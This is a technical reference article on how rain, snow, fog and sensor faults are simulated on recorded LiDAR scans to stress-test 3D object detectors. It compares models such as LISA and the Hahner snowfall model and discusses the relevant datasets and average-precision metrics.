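# Simulated rain, snow and sensor noise for testing LiDAR object detectors

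## What does a LiDAR detector work from, and what do rain, snow and sensor faults do to it?

LiDAR (light detection and ranging) measures distance with laser light. Most research vehicles for automated driving carry a LiDAR on the roof, which sweeps its beams around the car several times a second. Each sweep, or scan, produces a point cloud, which is a set of points that each have a 3D position and an intensity. A LiDAR object detector is a neural network that takes in a point cloud and outputs boxes around the cars, pedestrians and cyclists in it. Researchers mostly train and test these networks on scans from clear days. Rain, snow, fog and faults inside the sensor all change the points, and labelled scans from such conditions are scarce. Some researchers therefore simulate these conditions by altering clear scans, then measure how much worse the detectors do on them.

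### From a pulse of light to a point

A pulsed LiDAR sends out a short flash of infrared light and times the echo. The light covers the distance twice, so the range is R = cτ/2, where c is the speed of light and τ is the delay. An echo from a car 50 m away arrives after about 333 nanoseconds. *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2022) omits the factor of 1/2, apparently by mistake, since its later equations account for the round trip.

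A point measured at range R by a beam with azimuth φ and elevation ε lies at x = R cos ε cos φ, y = R cos ε sin φ, z = R sin ε. The data sheet for a widely used 64-beam sensor, Velodyne's *HDL-64E* (2018), lists distance, intensity, rotation angle and a time stamp as the output, at about 1.3 million points per second. At ten turns a second, that is about 130,000 points per scan (calculated for this reference).

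How much light comes back matters as much as when. For a surface wider than the beam, Hahner and colleagues give the received power as

P = C · P₀ · ρ · cos β / R²

where P₀ is the power sent out, ρ the reflectivity of the surface (the share of incoming light that it sends back), β the angle between the beam and the perpendicular to the surface, and C a constant of the sensor. The square comes from the return journey. A car door catches the whole narrow beam at 20 m and at 60 m alike, but it scatters the light in all directions, and the scattered light spreads over an area that grows with R² while the receiving lens stays the same size. The door at 60 m therefore returns a ninth of the power that it returns at 20 m. A raindrop is worse placed. It is narrower than the beam except very close to the sensor, so it catches only a share of the pulse, and that share also shrinks with the square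 of the distance. In the rain model of Kilic, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)*, the echo of a drop thus fades with the fourth power of distance, even before the rain in between takes its part. Drops matter chiefly when they are near.

*Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019), the paper behind the Waymo Open Dataset, defines the stored intensity as a measure of return strength that is only "partly based on the reflectivity" of the object. Distance, angle and hardware also affect it, and manufacturers correct for some of this. Velodyne's correction depends on range and differs from laser to laser, and Hahner and colleagues undo it before computing snow and reapply it afterwards. Ouster's *Calibrated Reflectivity* documents a different scale: values from 0 to 100 give the percentage reflectivity of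 a matt surface, and values from 101 to 255 form a logarithmic range for retroreflectors such as road signs, with 255 standing for a target 864 times as strong as a perfect matt one. The same number can therefore mean different things in two files. A weather model that scales the stored number down by the computed loss of light is right only where that number is proportional to power.

### Boxes, overlap and average precision

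*Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) represents each detected box with nine values: the three coordinates of its centre, its width, height, length and heading angle, a class such as "car", and a confidence score.

An evaluator judges a detector's box by comparing it with the box a human annotator drew. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the volume the two boxes share divided by the volume they cover together. It runs from 0 to 1. If a detector gets the size and heading of a 4 m car exactly right but places the box 0.5 m too far forward, the IoU is 0.78. At 0.8 m it is 0.67 (calculations made for this reference). KITTI, the oldest of the common benchmarks, requires an IoU of at least 0.7 for a car, so the second box counts as both a missed car and a false detection. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) instead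 matches boxes by the distance between their centres on the ground, because a pedestrian box with a small position error can have an IoU of zero. It averages results over distance limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m, and the box with the 0.8 m error passes three of the four.

Average precision (AP) turns many such matches into one score. The evaluator sorts the boxes by confidence and goes down the list, noting at each step the precision p (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and the recall r (the share of real objects found so far). Sun and colleagues then compute

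AP = 100 ∫₀¹ max{p(r′) : r′ ≥ r} dr

which is the area under the precision-recall curve, after raising each precision to the best value at that recall or beyond. Take a scene with four cars, and a detector whose ranked boxes are correct, correct, false, correct, false. Its AP is 68.8. Now let a cloud of snow points produce one more false box with the highest score of all. The detector still finds the same three cars, but AP drops to 48.3 (calculations made for this reference). Weather can cost AP by hiding objects, by inventing them or by shifting boxes, and the single score does not separate these. Nor is a point of AP on nuScenes the same quantity as a point on KITTI.

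### How detectors read a point cloud

A point cloud is an unordered list of points, dense near the sensor and sparse far away, and detectors differ in how they organise it. Voxel-based detectors divide space into small 3D cells (voxels), summarise the points in each cell and run a convolutional network over the grid. This is fast but loses some detail. PointPillars uses tall columns instead of small cells; some authors treat it as a separate class, while Kilic and colleagues count it as voxel-based. Point-based detectors compute features directly from the points, which keeps the exact geometry but takes more computing time on large scans. Mixed designs combine the voxel-based and point-based approaches.

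Detectors also differ in how they produce boxes. One-stage detectors predict boxes directly from features. Two-stage detectors first propose boxes, then refine each one using the features inside it, which usually places the boxes more accurately but takes longer. The table follows the classifications of Li and colleagues and of Yang and Bos (2026), in *Beyond the Snowflakes*.

| Detector | Works on | Stages |
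|---|---|---|
| SECOND | voxels | one |
| PointPillars | columns | one |
| Voxel R-CNN | voxels | two |
| 3DSSD | points | one |
| PointRCNN | points | two |
| Part-A² | points | two |
| SA-SSD | voxels and points | one |
| PV-RCNN | voxels and points | two |

Grouping points into cells plausibly helps in bad weather, because a stray point or two changes a cell's summary only slightly, whereas a point-based network takes every stray point directly as input. Yang and Bos offer this explanation for why a SECOND variant did best in their tests on snowy scans.

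### What weather and faults do to the points

Attenuation is the loss of laser power as light travels through rain, snow or fog. Particles scatter and absorb the light on its way out and back, and its power falls exponentially with path length, at a rate per metre called the extinction coefficient, α. When an echo is weaker than the receiver's noise, the sensor reports no point, so distant and dark objects disappear first from the data. *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber et al., 2019) reports fog-chamber tests in which LiDAR sensors that otherwise reach 100 m or more had a range of only 25 m when visibility was below 50 m.

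Some of the scattered light returns to the sensor as backscatter and can create false points, most of them close to the car. Many sensors keep only the strongest echo of each pulse, so if a snowflake at 5 m returns a stronger echo than a car at 40 m, the scan gains a false point and loses a true one. *Fog-FWL* (2026) describes a dataset that stores the full curve of returning light over time, and reports that conventional peak detection discards most returns from objects in dense fog. Part of the loss therefore happens when the sensor picks peaks, and an ordinary point cloud does not record the rejected echoes. Sun and colleagues found that a return in the raw signal that is both weak and stretched out in time probably comes from dust, fog or rain, though weakness alone is little evidence of this.

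The echoes that still reach the sensor are weaker, and a weak echo is harder to time. This causes range noise, a random error in the measured distance, which scatters the points on a flat car door in front of and behind its surface.

Wet surfaces also cause missing returns, because a film of water makes a road behave more like a mirror and a beam that hits it at a shallow angle mostly reflects away from the sensor. Hahner and colleagues examined real scans from northern Europe and concluded that wetness is the main cause of missing points on road surfaces. These gaps can appear even after the rain has stopped.

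Sensor faults can also corrupt a scan in clear weather. Li and colleagues list the known causes: strong sunlight raises the noise level, vibration and poor ranging accuracy displace points, and failing lasers remove them. The effects can resemble those of weather, but the pattern differs. A dead laser in a rotating sensor removes a whole ring of the scan at every distance, whereas attenuation by rain or snow thins out the points on distant and dark surfaces.

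### The recorded data, and why matched pairs are rare

Seven datasets recur in this field.

- KITTI, from Karlsruhe in Germany, has 7,481 training and 7,518 test scans according to cvlibs' *Object Detection Evaluation*, all in clear weather.
- nuScenes has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds from Boston and Singapore, recorded with a 32-beam LiDAR, and 19.4% of its labelled frames show rain.
- Waymo Open has 1,150 scenes from San Francisco, Phoenix and Mountain View, recorded with five LiDARs per car.
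- STF, the *Seeing Through Fog* dataset of Bijelic and colleagues, covers 10,000 km of driving in northern Europe with labelled fog, snow and rain.
- Boreas repeats one route in Toronto over a year with a 128-beam LiDAR, in sun, rain and snow.
- CADC, which Pitropov, Garcia and colleagues (2020), in *Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset*, recorded in and around Waterloo, Ontario, has 7,000 labelled winter frames from a 32-beam LiDAR.
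- WADS, from Michigan's Upper Peninsula, contains heavier snowfall; *LiSnowNet* (2022) counts 1,828 scans with a label on every point, including classes for falling and accumulated snow.

The datasets do not always have the labels a study needs. CADC has boxes but, as *LIORNet* (2026) points out, no labels on the snow points. WADS originally had labels on the snow points but no boxes, until Yang and Bos added boxes for 30,104 cars in October 2026.

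Bad weather is rare. Bijelic and colleagues cite an estimate that thick fog occurs in 0.01% of typical driving in North America. They drove for weeks in northern winters, collected 1.4 million frames and labelled every hundredth, which gave them about 5,500 clear frames, 4,000 in snow or rain, and 1,000 each in light and dense fog. More bad-weather data has become available since. Aksoy's *Release of Snowy Scenes* (August 2026) announced a Finnish dataset with 22,000 samples. But its recordings are all snowy, and a clean comparison needs the same street with and without snow.

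Nobody can record the same traffic in both clear and bad weather, because it has moved on by the time the weather changes. Tang, Sedwards and colleagues (2025), in *How Hard is Snow?*, came closest. They searched more than 400 clear sequences, recorded by the same car in the same area and period as CADC, for the best match to each of CADC's 74 snowy sequences. They found no close match for 21 of them. Even in the finished pairs, cars tend to drive faster in the clear sequence, and fewer are parked. The budget also covered labels for only roughly 30% of the new frames. Boreas repeats the same route, but Burnett, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Boreas*, provide 3D boxes only for sunny days. Its successor, described by Lisus, Leung and Barfoot (2026) in *Boreas Road Trip*, repeats nine routes, only some of them in different weather, and its benchmarks test how well a car tracks its own position,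 not object detection.

In *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026), detectors trained on clear KITTI scans reach car scores between 6.8 and 18.4 on snowy scans from CADC, while training on CADC itself gives 47.9 to 56.9. The two datasets differ in country, car and sensor as well as weather. Tang and colleagues kept the country, car and sensor the same. Their detector, trained on clear scans, scored 73.5 AP on clear validation scans and 64.2 on snowy ones, a loss of about 9 points. The two studies use different metrics and detectors, so their results can't be subtracted from each other, but much of the larger gap probably has little to do with snow.

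Yang and Bos found the opposite trend. They sorted the frames of WADS and CADC by the amount of falling snow, and AP rose with snowfall for all five detectors. Falling snow does harm detection, even though AP rose with it, because filtering out the LiDAR returns from snow raised AP on WADS by 6.7 points on average. The upward trend remained after filtering. Cars in the snowier frames had more LiDAR returns (a correlation of 0.82 with snowfall on WADS), probably because the snow lying on them added bulk and covered shiny paint, which reflects a slanting beam away, with a matt white surface.

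### Simulation, and the idea of a stress test

Researchers use simulation in three ways to make up for the missing pairs. The most common, and the main subject here, is to alter recorded scans. A program takes a real clear-weather scan, calculates what rain or snow would do to the beam for each point, and then keeps, weakens, moves or deletes the point, or replaces it with a false one nearer the sensor. The street, the traffic and the human labels stay the same. *DenoiseCP-Net* (2025) uses this method for cars that share their sensor data, a task for which no real bad-weather dataset existed. The method is limited because the program can only use what the sensor stored, which excludes rejected echoes. Tang and colleagues also found in 2025 that no such method modelled snow lying on roads and cars, and Yang and Bos still listed that as future work in late 2026.

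A driving simulator instead renders the whole scene, with virtual cars, weather and LiDAR. Labels are exact and every condition is adjustable, but the clean scan is artificial as well as the weather. Intensity also needs calibration. Siemens explains in its support pages how a user must record the power returned by test targets and derive a conversion to calibrated reflectivity.

The remaining option is to learn a generator from data. Earlier work translated sunny scans into bad-weather scans using generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces samples and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) combines learning with physical models. A learned generator can reproduce effects that nobody has written a formula for. But it needs real bad-weather scans to learn from, and it may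 also reproduce other differences between those scans and the clear ones, such as Yang and Bos's snow-covered cars.

Altering recorded scans suits stress tests because the scene stays fixed while a single disturbance varies. The tester runs a detector on a clean scan, applies one corruption (a defined alteration that stands for a real disturbance) at a chosen severity level, runs the same detector again and compares the AP. Traffic, sensor and labels are identical in both runs, so any difference in AP comes from the corruption. The method also produces more test data without new recordings. Li and colleagues made 1,122,150 test examples from 7,481 KITTI scans by applying 25 corruptions at six severities.

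However, because the labels are fixed, a detector is still penalized for missing a distant car after simulated fog has deleted every point on it. Annotators of real scans often follow a different rule. In nuScenes, they label an object only if at least one LiDAR or radar point falls on it, so a car that real rain had hidden from both sensors would not count against the detector.

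## How is rain simulated on a recorded scan?

The LISA model, published by Kilic and colleagues in 2021, uses the rain rate and a few figures from the sensor's data sheet to calculate the rain's attenuation and backscatter. A simulation from April 2026 still builds on LISA.

### From the rain rate to the loss of light

LISA first turns the rain rate into a population of drops. It uses the Marshall-Palmer distribution, a 1948 fit to measured raindrops, in which the number of drops falls exponentially with their diameter D:

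N(D) = N₀ exp(−ΛD)

N(D) is the number of drops per cubic metre of air and per millimetre of diameter. In the standard form, N₀ is 8,000 and Λ is 4.1 · Rr^(−0.21) per millimetre, where Rr is the rain rate in mm/h. Heavier rain makes Λ smaller, which means more large drops. At 10 mm/h, a cubic metre of air holds about 2,800 drops wider than 0.05 mm, and about 250 of them are wider than 1 mm (calculated for this reference).

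The next step is to find how much light these drops take out of the beam. A drop's extinction efficiency, Q, is the light it removes divided by the light that falls on its cross-section. Mie theory, the exact solution of Maxwell's equations for a sphere, gives Q for any diameter and wavelength. The solution is an infinite series, so Kilic and colleagues leave the summing to an open-source program, PyMieScatt, with the wavelength set to 905 nm. Adding up all drop sizes gives the extinction coefficient:

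α = (π/4) ∫ D² Q(D) N(D) dD

Nearly all raindrops are much wider than the laser's wavelength. For such drops, Q is close to 2 because diffraction deflects about as much light as the drop intercepts. Setting Q to 2 reduces the integral to πN₀/Λ³, which is 0.00156 per metre at 10 mm/h (calculated for this reference).

Kilic and colleagues check their Mie values against an older formula for attenuation in decibels per kilometre, α = 1.45 · Rr^0.64, where Rr is the rain rate in mm/h. The formula comes within 25% of measured values. At 10 mm/h it gives 6.3 dB/km. Multiplying by ln(10)/10,000 converts this to 0.00146 per metre, about 6% below the hand calculation.

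The light crosses the rain twice, so rain reduces the echo from an object at range R to exp(−2αR) of its strength in clear air. In this model, even fairly heavy rain of 10 mm/h weakens the echo only modestly, to 92% at 30 m and 75% at 100 m (calculated for this reference).

### Placing drops in the beam

LISA also places individual drops at random in each beam, because an average loss rate cannot produce false points. Kilic and colleagues therefore call it a hybrid Monte Carlo method. It includes every drop wider than 0.05 mm.

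The beam is a narrow cone whose width at distance r is Θr, where Θ is the divergence. With a divergence of 3 milliradians, the beam is 6 mm wide at 2 m and 9 cm wide at 30 m. In rain of 10 mm/h, multiplying the volume of the cone by the density of drops gives about 180 drops between the sensor and an object at 30 m (calculated for this reference). Each drop gets a random diameter from the Marshall-Palmer distribution and a reflectivity of about 2%, from the Fresnel equation for water.

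Each drop also needs a distance from the sensor. The volume of a cone up to distance r grows with r³, so drops spread evenly through it have distances R · u^(1/3), where R is the distance to the object and u is a random number between 0 and 1. The LISA paper prints the exponent as −1/3, but the minus sign is a misprint, since it would put every drop at or behind the object. The positive exponent also matches the paper's text, which describes a number of drops that rises with the square of the distance.

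LISA then compares echoes, in arbitrary units. For an object of reflectivity ρ, and for a drop of diameter D and reflectivity ρ_d at distance r, the returned powers are

P_object = ρ exp(−2αR) / R²

P_drop = ρ_d exp(−2αr) / r² · min{(D/Θr)², 1}

The last factor is the share of the beam that the drop covers. For ρ, LISA takes the intensity stored in the scan. The weakest detectable echo is

P_min = 0.9 / R_max²

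where R_max is the maximum range on the data sheet, which manufacturers usually state for a surface of 90% reflectivity. LISA picks the drop with the strongest echo, and one of three things happens to the recorded point:

- If neither the object nor the drop reaches P_min, the point is lost.
- If the drop's echo is stronger than the object's, the point moves along the beam to the drop and takes on the drop's very low intensity.
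- Otherwise the point stays. Its intensity shrinks by the factor exp(−2αR), and its range receives a random error with standard deviation σ = ΔR / √(2 · SNR).

ΔR is the sensor's range accuracy, which Kilic and colleagues set to 9 cm. SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, the power of the echo divided by the power of the noise.

### One beam in numbers

This example uses rain of 10 mm/h and the settings that Kilic and colleagues chose for KITTI, a maximum range of 120 m and a divergence of 3 milliradians. The beam hits an object at 30 m, and the raindrop with the strongest return is 1 mm wide and 2 m from the sensor. The table gives the powers (calculated for this reference).

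| Echo | Calculation | Power, in units of 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Detection limit | 0.9 / 120² | 0.63 |
| Object of reflectivity 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.916 / 30² | 1.02 |
| Drop | 0.02 × 0.994 / 2² × (1/6)² | 1.4 |
| Object of reflectivity 0.3 | 0.3 × 0.916 / 30² | 3.05 |

If the object is dark, a point from the drop at 2 m replaces the object's point at 30 m, with an intensity of about 0.0006. The brighter object keeps its point, but the point's intensity falls from 0.3 to 0.275. If the detection limit is also used as the noise power, that point's range error has a standard deviation of 2.9 cm.

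The outcome depends heavily on the drop's distance from the sensor. At 2.2 m, the sensor would report the dark object instead of the same drop, and beyond 2.4 m it could not detect the drop at all. Over all drop sizes, the sensor would report a drop for roughly 2% of the beams aimed at the dark object (calculated for this reference).

The same arithmetic shows that the range noise LISA adds has little to do with rain. For the brighter object, the formula gives 2.8 cm in dry air and 2.9 cm at 10 mm/h. A recorded point already contains the sensor's own range error, so LISA in effect adds that error a second time.

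The algorithm can also delete points that the rain would not remove. At 60 m, its detection limit corresponds to a reflectivity of 0.225 in dry air and 0.268 in rain of 10 mm/h (calculated for this reference). The real sensor evidently detected any point recorded at 60 m with a stored intensity of 0.2, but the algorithm as printed deletes that point in even the lightest drizzle. Stored intensity is often not a true reflectivity, and the sensor's real range limit may differ from the one on its data sheet. In a dataset with low stored intensities, this mismatch could delete more points than the simulated rain does.

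Kilic and colleagues draw a rain rate for each scan from an exponential distribution with parameter 0.05, which on the usual reading means an average of 20 mm/h. About 29% of the scans would then have more than 25 mm/h (calculated for this reference). Natural rain rarely exceeds that rate, according to *Predicting the Influence of Rain on LIDAR in ADAS* (Goodin, Carruth and colleagues, 2019).

### Two earlier models and LISA's objections to them

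LISA takes its detection limit from Goodin and colleagues, who wrote their model for a driving simulator in which the program knows the true reflectivity of every surface. The simulator first computes each range and intensity without rain. The model then adds a random range error, reduces the intensity by the factor exp(−2αR) and deletes the point if the result falls below the limit. It differs from LISA mainly in the size of α:

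α = 0.01 · Rr^0.6 per metre

At 10 mm/h this gives an extinction coefficient of 0.040 per metre, 27 times LISA's value. An object at 30 m then returns 9% of its clear-air echo, compared with 92% using LISA's value, and with a maximum range of 120 m both objects in the worked example disappear (calculated for this reference).

Goodin and colleagues fitted the formula to another group's measurements of how rain lowered the intensity recorded by a 16-beam Velodyne. The fit treats the whole drop as loss along the path, but wet surfaces also reflect less light, and water on the sensor's cover blocks some light. Neither of these losses grows with distance, so including them in the fit would exaggerate the effect of rain on far objects. This may explain part of the gap.

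The range noise is also large. Goodin and colleagues report that almost all measured errors were below 2% of the range, but they use 2% as the standard deviation, which lets about a third of the errors exceed it. At 30 m the standard deviation is 60 cm, about 20 times LISA's (calculated for this reference). Kilic and colleagues argue that the model overestimates rain and leaves scans with too many missing and scattered points. They also want range noise to depend on the strength of each echo, but in Goodin's model it depends on the rain rate and the distance.

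Goodin and colleagues leave out false points because earlier studies had found them very unlikely with modern automotive sensors. Measurements published later that year in *CNN-based Lidar Point Cloud De-Noising in Adverse Weather* (Heinzler, Piewak and colleagues, 2019) suggest they are more common. In artificial rain in a climate chamber, drops caused 10.61% of the points at 15 mm/h, 0.73% at 33 mm/h and 4.70% at 55 mm/h. LISA's 2% is of the same order. But the measured shares do not rise consistently with the rain rate, so the chamber results may not apply to natural rain.

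A program can still detect an object when rain reduces the number of points in a scan. In their own test, Goodin and colleagues simulated a car driving towards a concrete barrier about 1 m tall and 2 m wide, and used a simple clustering program to detect the barrier. The number of points per scan fell as the rain grew heavier, but the distance at which the program detected the barrier hardly changed until the rain reached 17 mm/h. Even at 45 mm/h, that distance was only 6 m shorter.

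The other earlier model comes from Bijelic and colleagues and was meant for fog. It first computes the greatest distance at which the sensor can still detect an object with stored intensity L:

d_max = ln((L + g) / n) / (2α)

Here g is the receiver's gain and n is its noise floor. Bijelic and colleagues arrived at g = 0.35 and n = 0.05 for the type of sensor used in KITTI through tests in a fog chamber. In their supplement, they invert the fraction but omit the minus sign, which would make every distance negative. Heinzler and colleagues print it with the sign.

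A point nearer than d_max keeps its position and only loses intensity. The published pseudo-code multiplies the intensity by exp(−αR), which accounts for the light's path in only one direction. A point beyond d_max either disappears, moves to a random distance, or moves to the distance ln(2)/α, where half the light is left. The model also uses random sine waves to vary α with direction and over time, imitating drifting fog banks.

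Kilic and colleagues compared this model with LISA on rain by feeding it the α they had computed for each rain rate. They object that Bijelic and colleagues draw the random distances evenly, although a drop near the sensor is much more likely to return a detectable echo. They also object that Bijelic and colleagues ignore the widening of the beam and the range noise of weak echoes, and choose α from a range of values instead of deriving it from the weather.

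The most serious objection is that the formula adds the gain g to the signal, whereas a real amplifier multiplies the signal. As a result, even a surface that returns no light counts as detectable, and at 10 mm/h it would remain so up to 670 m. Ignoring the random variation in α, the rain would have to reach about 146 mm/h before the model removed or moved any point within 120 m (calculated for this reference). This is probably why Kilic and colleagues saw hardly any loss of AP on KITTI with this model.

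The objection to the gain also applies in fog. However, Bijelic and colleagues' model fails in rain partly because of how Kilic and colleagues used it, since Bijelic and colleagues had fitted g and n to dense fog with a visibility of about 50 m or less. The next table compares the three models at 10 mm/h, with Bijelic and colleagues' model using LISA's α (calculated for this reference).

| Model | α per metre | Intensity kept at 30 m | False points from drops | Range noise at 30 m |
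|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA | 0.00146 | 92% | yes, close to the sensor | 2.9 cm for reflectivity 0.3 |
| Goodin and colleagues | 0.040 | 9% | none | 60 cm |
| Bijelic and colleagues | 0.00146 | 96% | only for objects beyond d_max | none |

In 2019, Heinzler and colleagues made their own rain version of the fog model to train a network that removes rain points. They fixed α at 0.01 per metre and the chance of a scattered point at 7.5%, and drew the intensities of the false points from a distribution fitted to their chamber data. An α of 0.01 corresponds to rain of 1 mm/h in Goodin and colleagues' formula, but to about 200 mm/h (calculated for this reference) in the formula that LISA uses as a check. A rain rate in mm/h is therefore a poor guide to the strength of a simulation unless the model is also known.

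### Drops that several beams share, and beams that hit nothing

LISA treats the laser pulse as infinitely short, so it compares the object with one drop at a time. If a real pulse lasts 5 nanoseconds, echoes from drops less than 75 cm apart overlap and add up. Three drops like the one in the worked example would together return a stronger echo than the object of reflectivity 0.3, but LISA would still keep the object (calculated for this reference). Kilic and colleagues accept this limitation to keep the computation simple, and note that dense clouds of drops would have to be added separately.

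LISA draws new drops for every beam, so neighbouring beams never hit the same drop. Heinzler and colleagues observed that a modern 32-beam sensor often records water in the air as a clump of several points. A detector, or a filter that removes isolated points, may handle clumps differently from LISA's scattered single points.

*Simulating Realistic Rain, Snow, and Fog Variations* (Teufel, Volk and colleagues, 2022) extends a 2018 model by Hasirlioglu and Riener, which could move points but not delete them. The newer program fills the whole field of view with one shared set of drops, up to 6 mm wide. For each recorded point, it sends out a bundle of rays as wide as the beam. If more than 15% of the rays hit drops, the program changes the point. When more than 80% of those hits fall on the same drop, it moves the point to that drop, because a single large drop can return a clear echo. When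 the hits are spread over several drops, it deletes the point.

This allows neighbouring beams to hit the same drop, but it omits LISA's power comparison. The thresholds don't depend on the object's brightness, so a road sign and a black tyre at the same place are equally likely to vanish. Teufel and colleagues set the intensities from recordings in the same kind of chamber, where 99.3% of the false points had less than 0.5% of the maximum intensity. This is consistent with the 0.0006 in the worked example. They also reduce the intensity of all remaining points by 10%, because wet surfaces reflect less.

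The PointPillars detector was tested with three drop-size distributions, including Marshall-Palmer. Its mean AP over all classes fell by 32.39 to 32.45 points with each, so the choice of distribution hardly matters, at least in this model. In July 2025, *DenoiseCP-Net* still used the same rain model, with the precipitation rate and the number of drops per volume as its settings.

LISA also misses the false points that real rain can produce on beams that hit nothing, such as those sent into open sky, because it processes only the points already in a scan. On these beams, a drop's return only has to reach the detection limit, since there is no return from an object that it must exceed. By LISA's formulas, about 3% of such beams would gain a point at 10 mm/h (calculated for this reference).

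*REHEARSE-3D* (2025) restores these beams by arranging each clean scan in a grid by azimuth and elevation. An empty cell marks a beam without a return, which the method enters as a point at maximum range with zero intensity. It then applies a rain model by Espineira and colleagues. If the model places a detectable drop in one of these beams, the scan gains a point; otherwise, the beam stays empty.

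### Spray from other cars

When traffic moves fast on a wet road, much of the water in front of a LiDAR is spray from other cars' tyres. Berk, Dura and colleagues (2019), in *A Stochastic Physical Simulation Framework to Quantify the Effect of Rainfall*, named spray as a problem their rain model left open, and LISA also omits it. Spray is hard to add to a recorded scan because the amount depends on each car's speed and the depth of the water under it.

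Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Realistic Rainy Weather Simulation for LiDARs in CARLA Simulator*, avoid this difficulty by building the whole scene in CARLA, an open driving simulator, which supplies the speed of every car. They attach a source of droplets to the rear wheels and model two kinds of spray: water that the grooves of the tyre pick up and throw backwards, and water that the tyre pushes out sideways. For the first kind, the volume per second is

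V = K · b · v · h

where K is the share of the tyre's width taken up by grooves, b the width of the tyre, v the speed of the car and h the depth of water in the grooves. A tyre 20 cm wide with a quarter of its width in grooves, filled to 3.5 mm, throws up nearly 5 litres per second at 100 km/h (calculated for this reference). The depth of water on the road follows from the rain rate, the slope, the texture of the surface and the distance the water has to drain. A random factor between 0.5 and 1.5 breaks the spray into separate clouds, like those that potholes cause in real Waymo scans.

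Every droplet is 1 mm wide, and the simulator moves droplets in groups of ten to save computing time. Their motion depends on gravity, crosswind and the turbulent air behind the car. A droplet disappears after 1.5 seconds, or sooner if it hits something or is more than 75 m from the sensor. Yang and colleagues recorded 10,000 frames this way on a simulated highway, with cars travelling at 80 to 100 km/h and rain of 30 to 60 mm/h.

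Intensity was harder to simulate because CARLA does not provide the reflectivity of its surfaces. Yang and colleagues therefore trained a network on Waymo scans to predict intensity from colour, object class, distance and one of four weather labels. The training scans had no labels for spray, and the predictions for spray points were poor, so they drew random values around 0.0025 for those points, based on their measurements of real spray. The paper gives 0.0004 as the variance of these values, but this figure fits the measured range of 0.002 to 0.003 only if it is the standard deviation.

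The simulated scans thus contain an effect that LISA lacks, but in rain far heavier than most drivers ever meet.

### Wet covers, moving cars and learned intensities

LISA does not model water on the sensor. Drops on the cover can block or bend a beam before it leaves the sensor, and because they stay there between scans, they disturb the same directions each time. LISA's random drops do not persist from one scan to the next. The model also leaves out the car's speed, although a moving sensor is hit by more rain. Researchers at Ontario Tech University addressed driving in rain in *A Multivariable Model for Predicting Automotive LiDAR Visibility Under Driving-In-Rain Conditions* (2026).

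*Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles* keeps LISA's geometry but replaces its intensities. It first uses LISA's method to add and remove points in artificial clear-weather scans. A generative network then assigns new intensities based on distance, surface angle and material reflectivity. Training penalizes the network for departing from a physical formula that includes the attenuation factor exp(−2αR), but also uses 5,000 rainy frames from Boreas, so the network can learn effects of wet surfaces that the formula omits.

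The paper calculates α with the same formula as LISA's check, 1.45 · Rr^0.64, at a fixed 30 mm/h, but gives no unit. The result, 12.8, is in decibels per kilometre, which equals 0.0029 per metre. Reading it as a plain rate per kilometre would make α more than four times too large (calculated for this reference).

The researchers measured how far simulated intensities were from real ones using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. It was 10.30 between the purely physical intensities and real rain in Boreas. The network's result was 0.12, but in an easier test where both the input and the target were real Boreas scans. The 10.30 also includes every difference between an artificial street and a Canadian one. The physical intensities were clearly far from the real ones, but the two figures do not measure how much the network improved on them.

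## How are snowfall, wet roads and fog simulated?

A snowflake reflects far more light than a raindrop. The 2022 snow model by Hahner and colleagues gives flakes a reflectivity of 0.9, while LISA gives raindrops about 0.02. Flakes are also larger and fewer, so a single flake can determine what happens to a beam. The snow model therefore places every flake individually and computes the whole curve of returning light, instead of comparing the object with one particle at a time. Researchers still used the model as a point of comparison in 2025 and 2026.

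### The curve of returning light

In the model of Hahner and colleagues, the power of the laser pulse rises and falls smoothly:

P_T(t) = P₀ sin²(πt / 2τ), for 0 ≤ t ≤ 2τ

Here τ is the width of the pulse at half its peak power, 10 nanoseconds for the Velodyne sensor used in STF. The received power at range R is the convolution of this pulse with a function H, which describes what would come back from an infinitely short flash:

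P(R) = C ∫₀^(2R/c) P_T(t) · H(R − ct/2) dt

The convolution adds up the echoes of the early and late parts of the pulse, each with its own delay. H is the product of two responses, one for the path through the air and one for the targets:

H(R) = T(R)² · ξ(R) / R² · H_T(R)

T is the share of light that passes through the air in one direction. Hahner and colleagues set it to 1 between the flakes. ξ describes how much the transmitted beam and the receiver's field of view overlap. The transmitter and receiver lenses sit side by side, so ξ is 0 right in front of the sensor and reaches 1 within about two metres.

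The targets are the object at distance R₀ and the flakes at distances R_j:

H_T(R) = (1/Θ) · [ρ₀ θ₀ δ(R − R₀) + ρ_s Σ θ_j δ(R − R_j)]

Θ is the opening angle of the beam, θ_j the part of it that flake j blocks, and θ₀ the part left over for the object. ρ₀ and ρ_s are the reflectivities of the object and of snow, and δ is a spike that puts each target at exactly one distance. The integral then gives one echo per target. For a flake it is

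P_j(R) = C P₀ ρ_s θ_j ξ(R_j) / (Θ R_j²) · sin²(π(R − R_j) / cτ), for R_j ≤ R ≤ R_j + cτ

The object's echo has the same form, with ρ₀, θ₀ and R₀. Since cτ is 3 m, each echo is 3 m long and peaks 1.5 m behind its target. The program adds up all the echoes, finds the highest peak and places the point 1.5 m closer to the sensor than that peak.

### Flakes in a flat slice

Hahner and colleagues place the flakes in two dimensions. Each of the sensor's 64 lasers gets its own flat disc with a radius of 80 m, which represents a slice through the falling snow. Flakes are opaque spheres, so they appear in the slice as circles. Hahner and colleagues set out the sampling in their supplement. The program draws a random centre for each flake, a random diameter, and a random distance between the flake's true centre and the slice, which fixes the size of the circle. It keeps only flakes that touch no other,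 and stops when the circles cover this share of the disc:

share = r / (w · v)

Here r is the snowfall rate measured as depth of meltwater, v is the speed at which the flakes fall, and w is the density of snow relative to water. The program then finds the flakes inside each beam and computes the angle each flake blocks.

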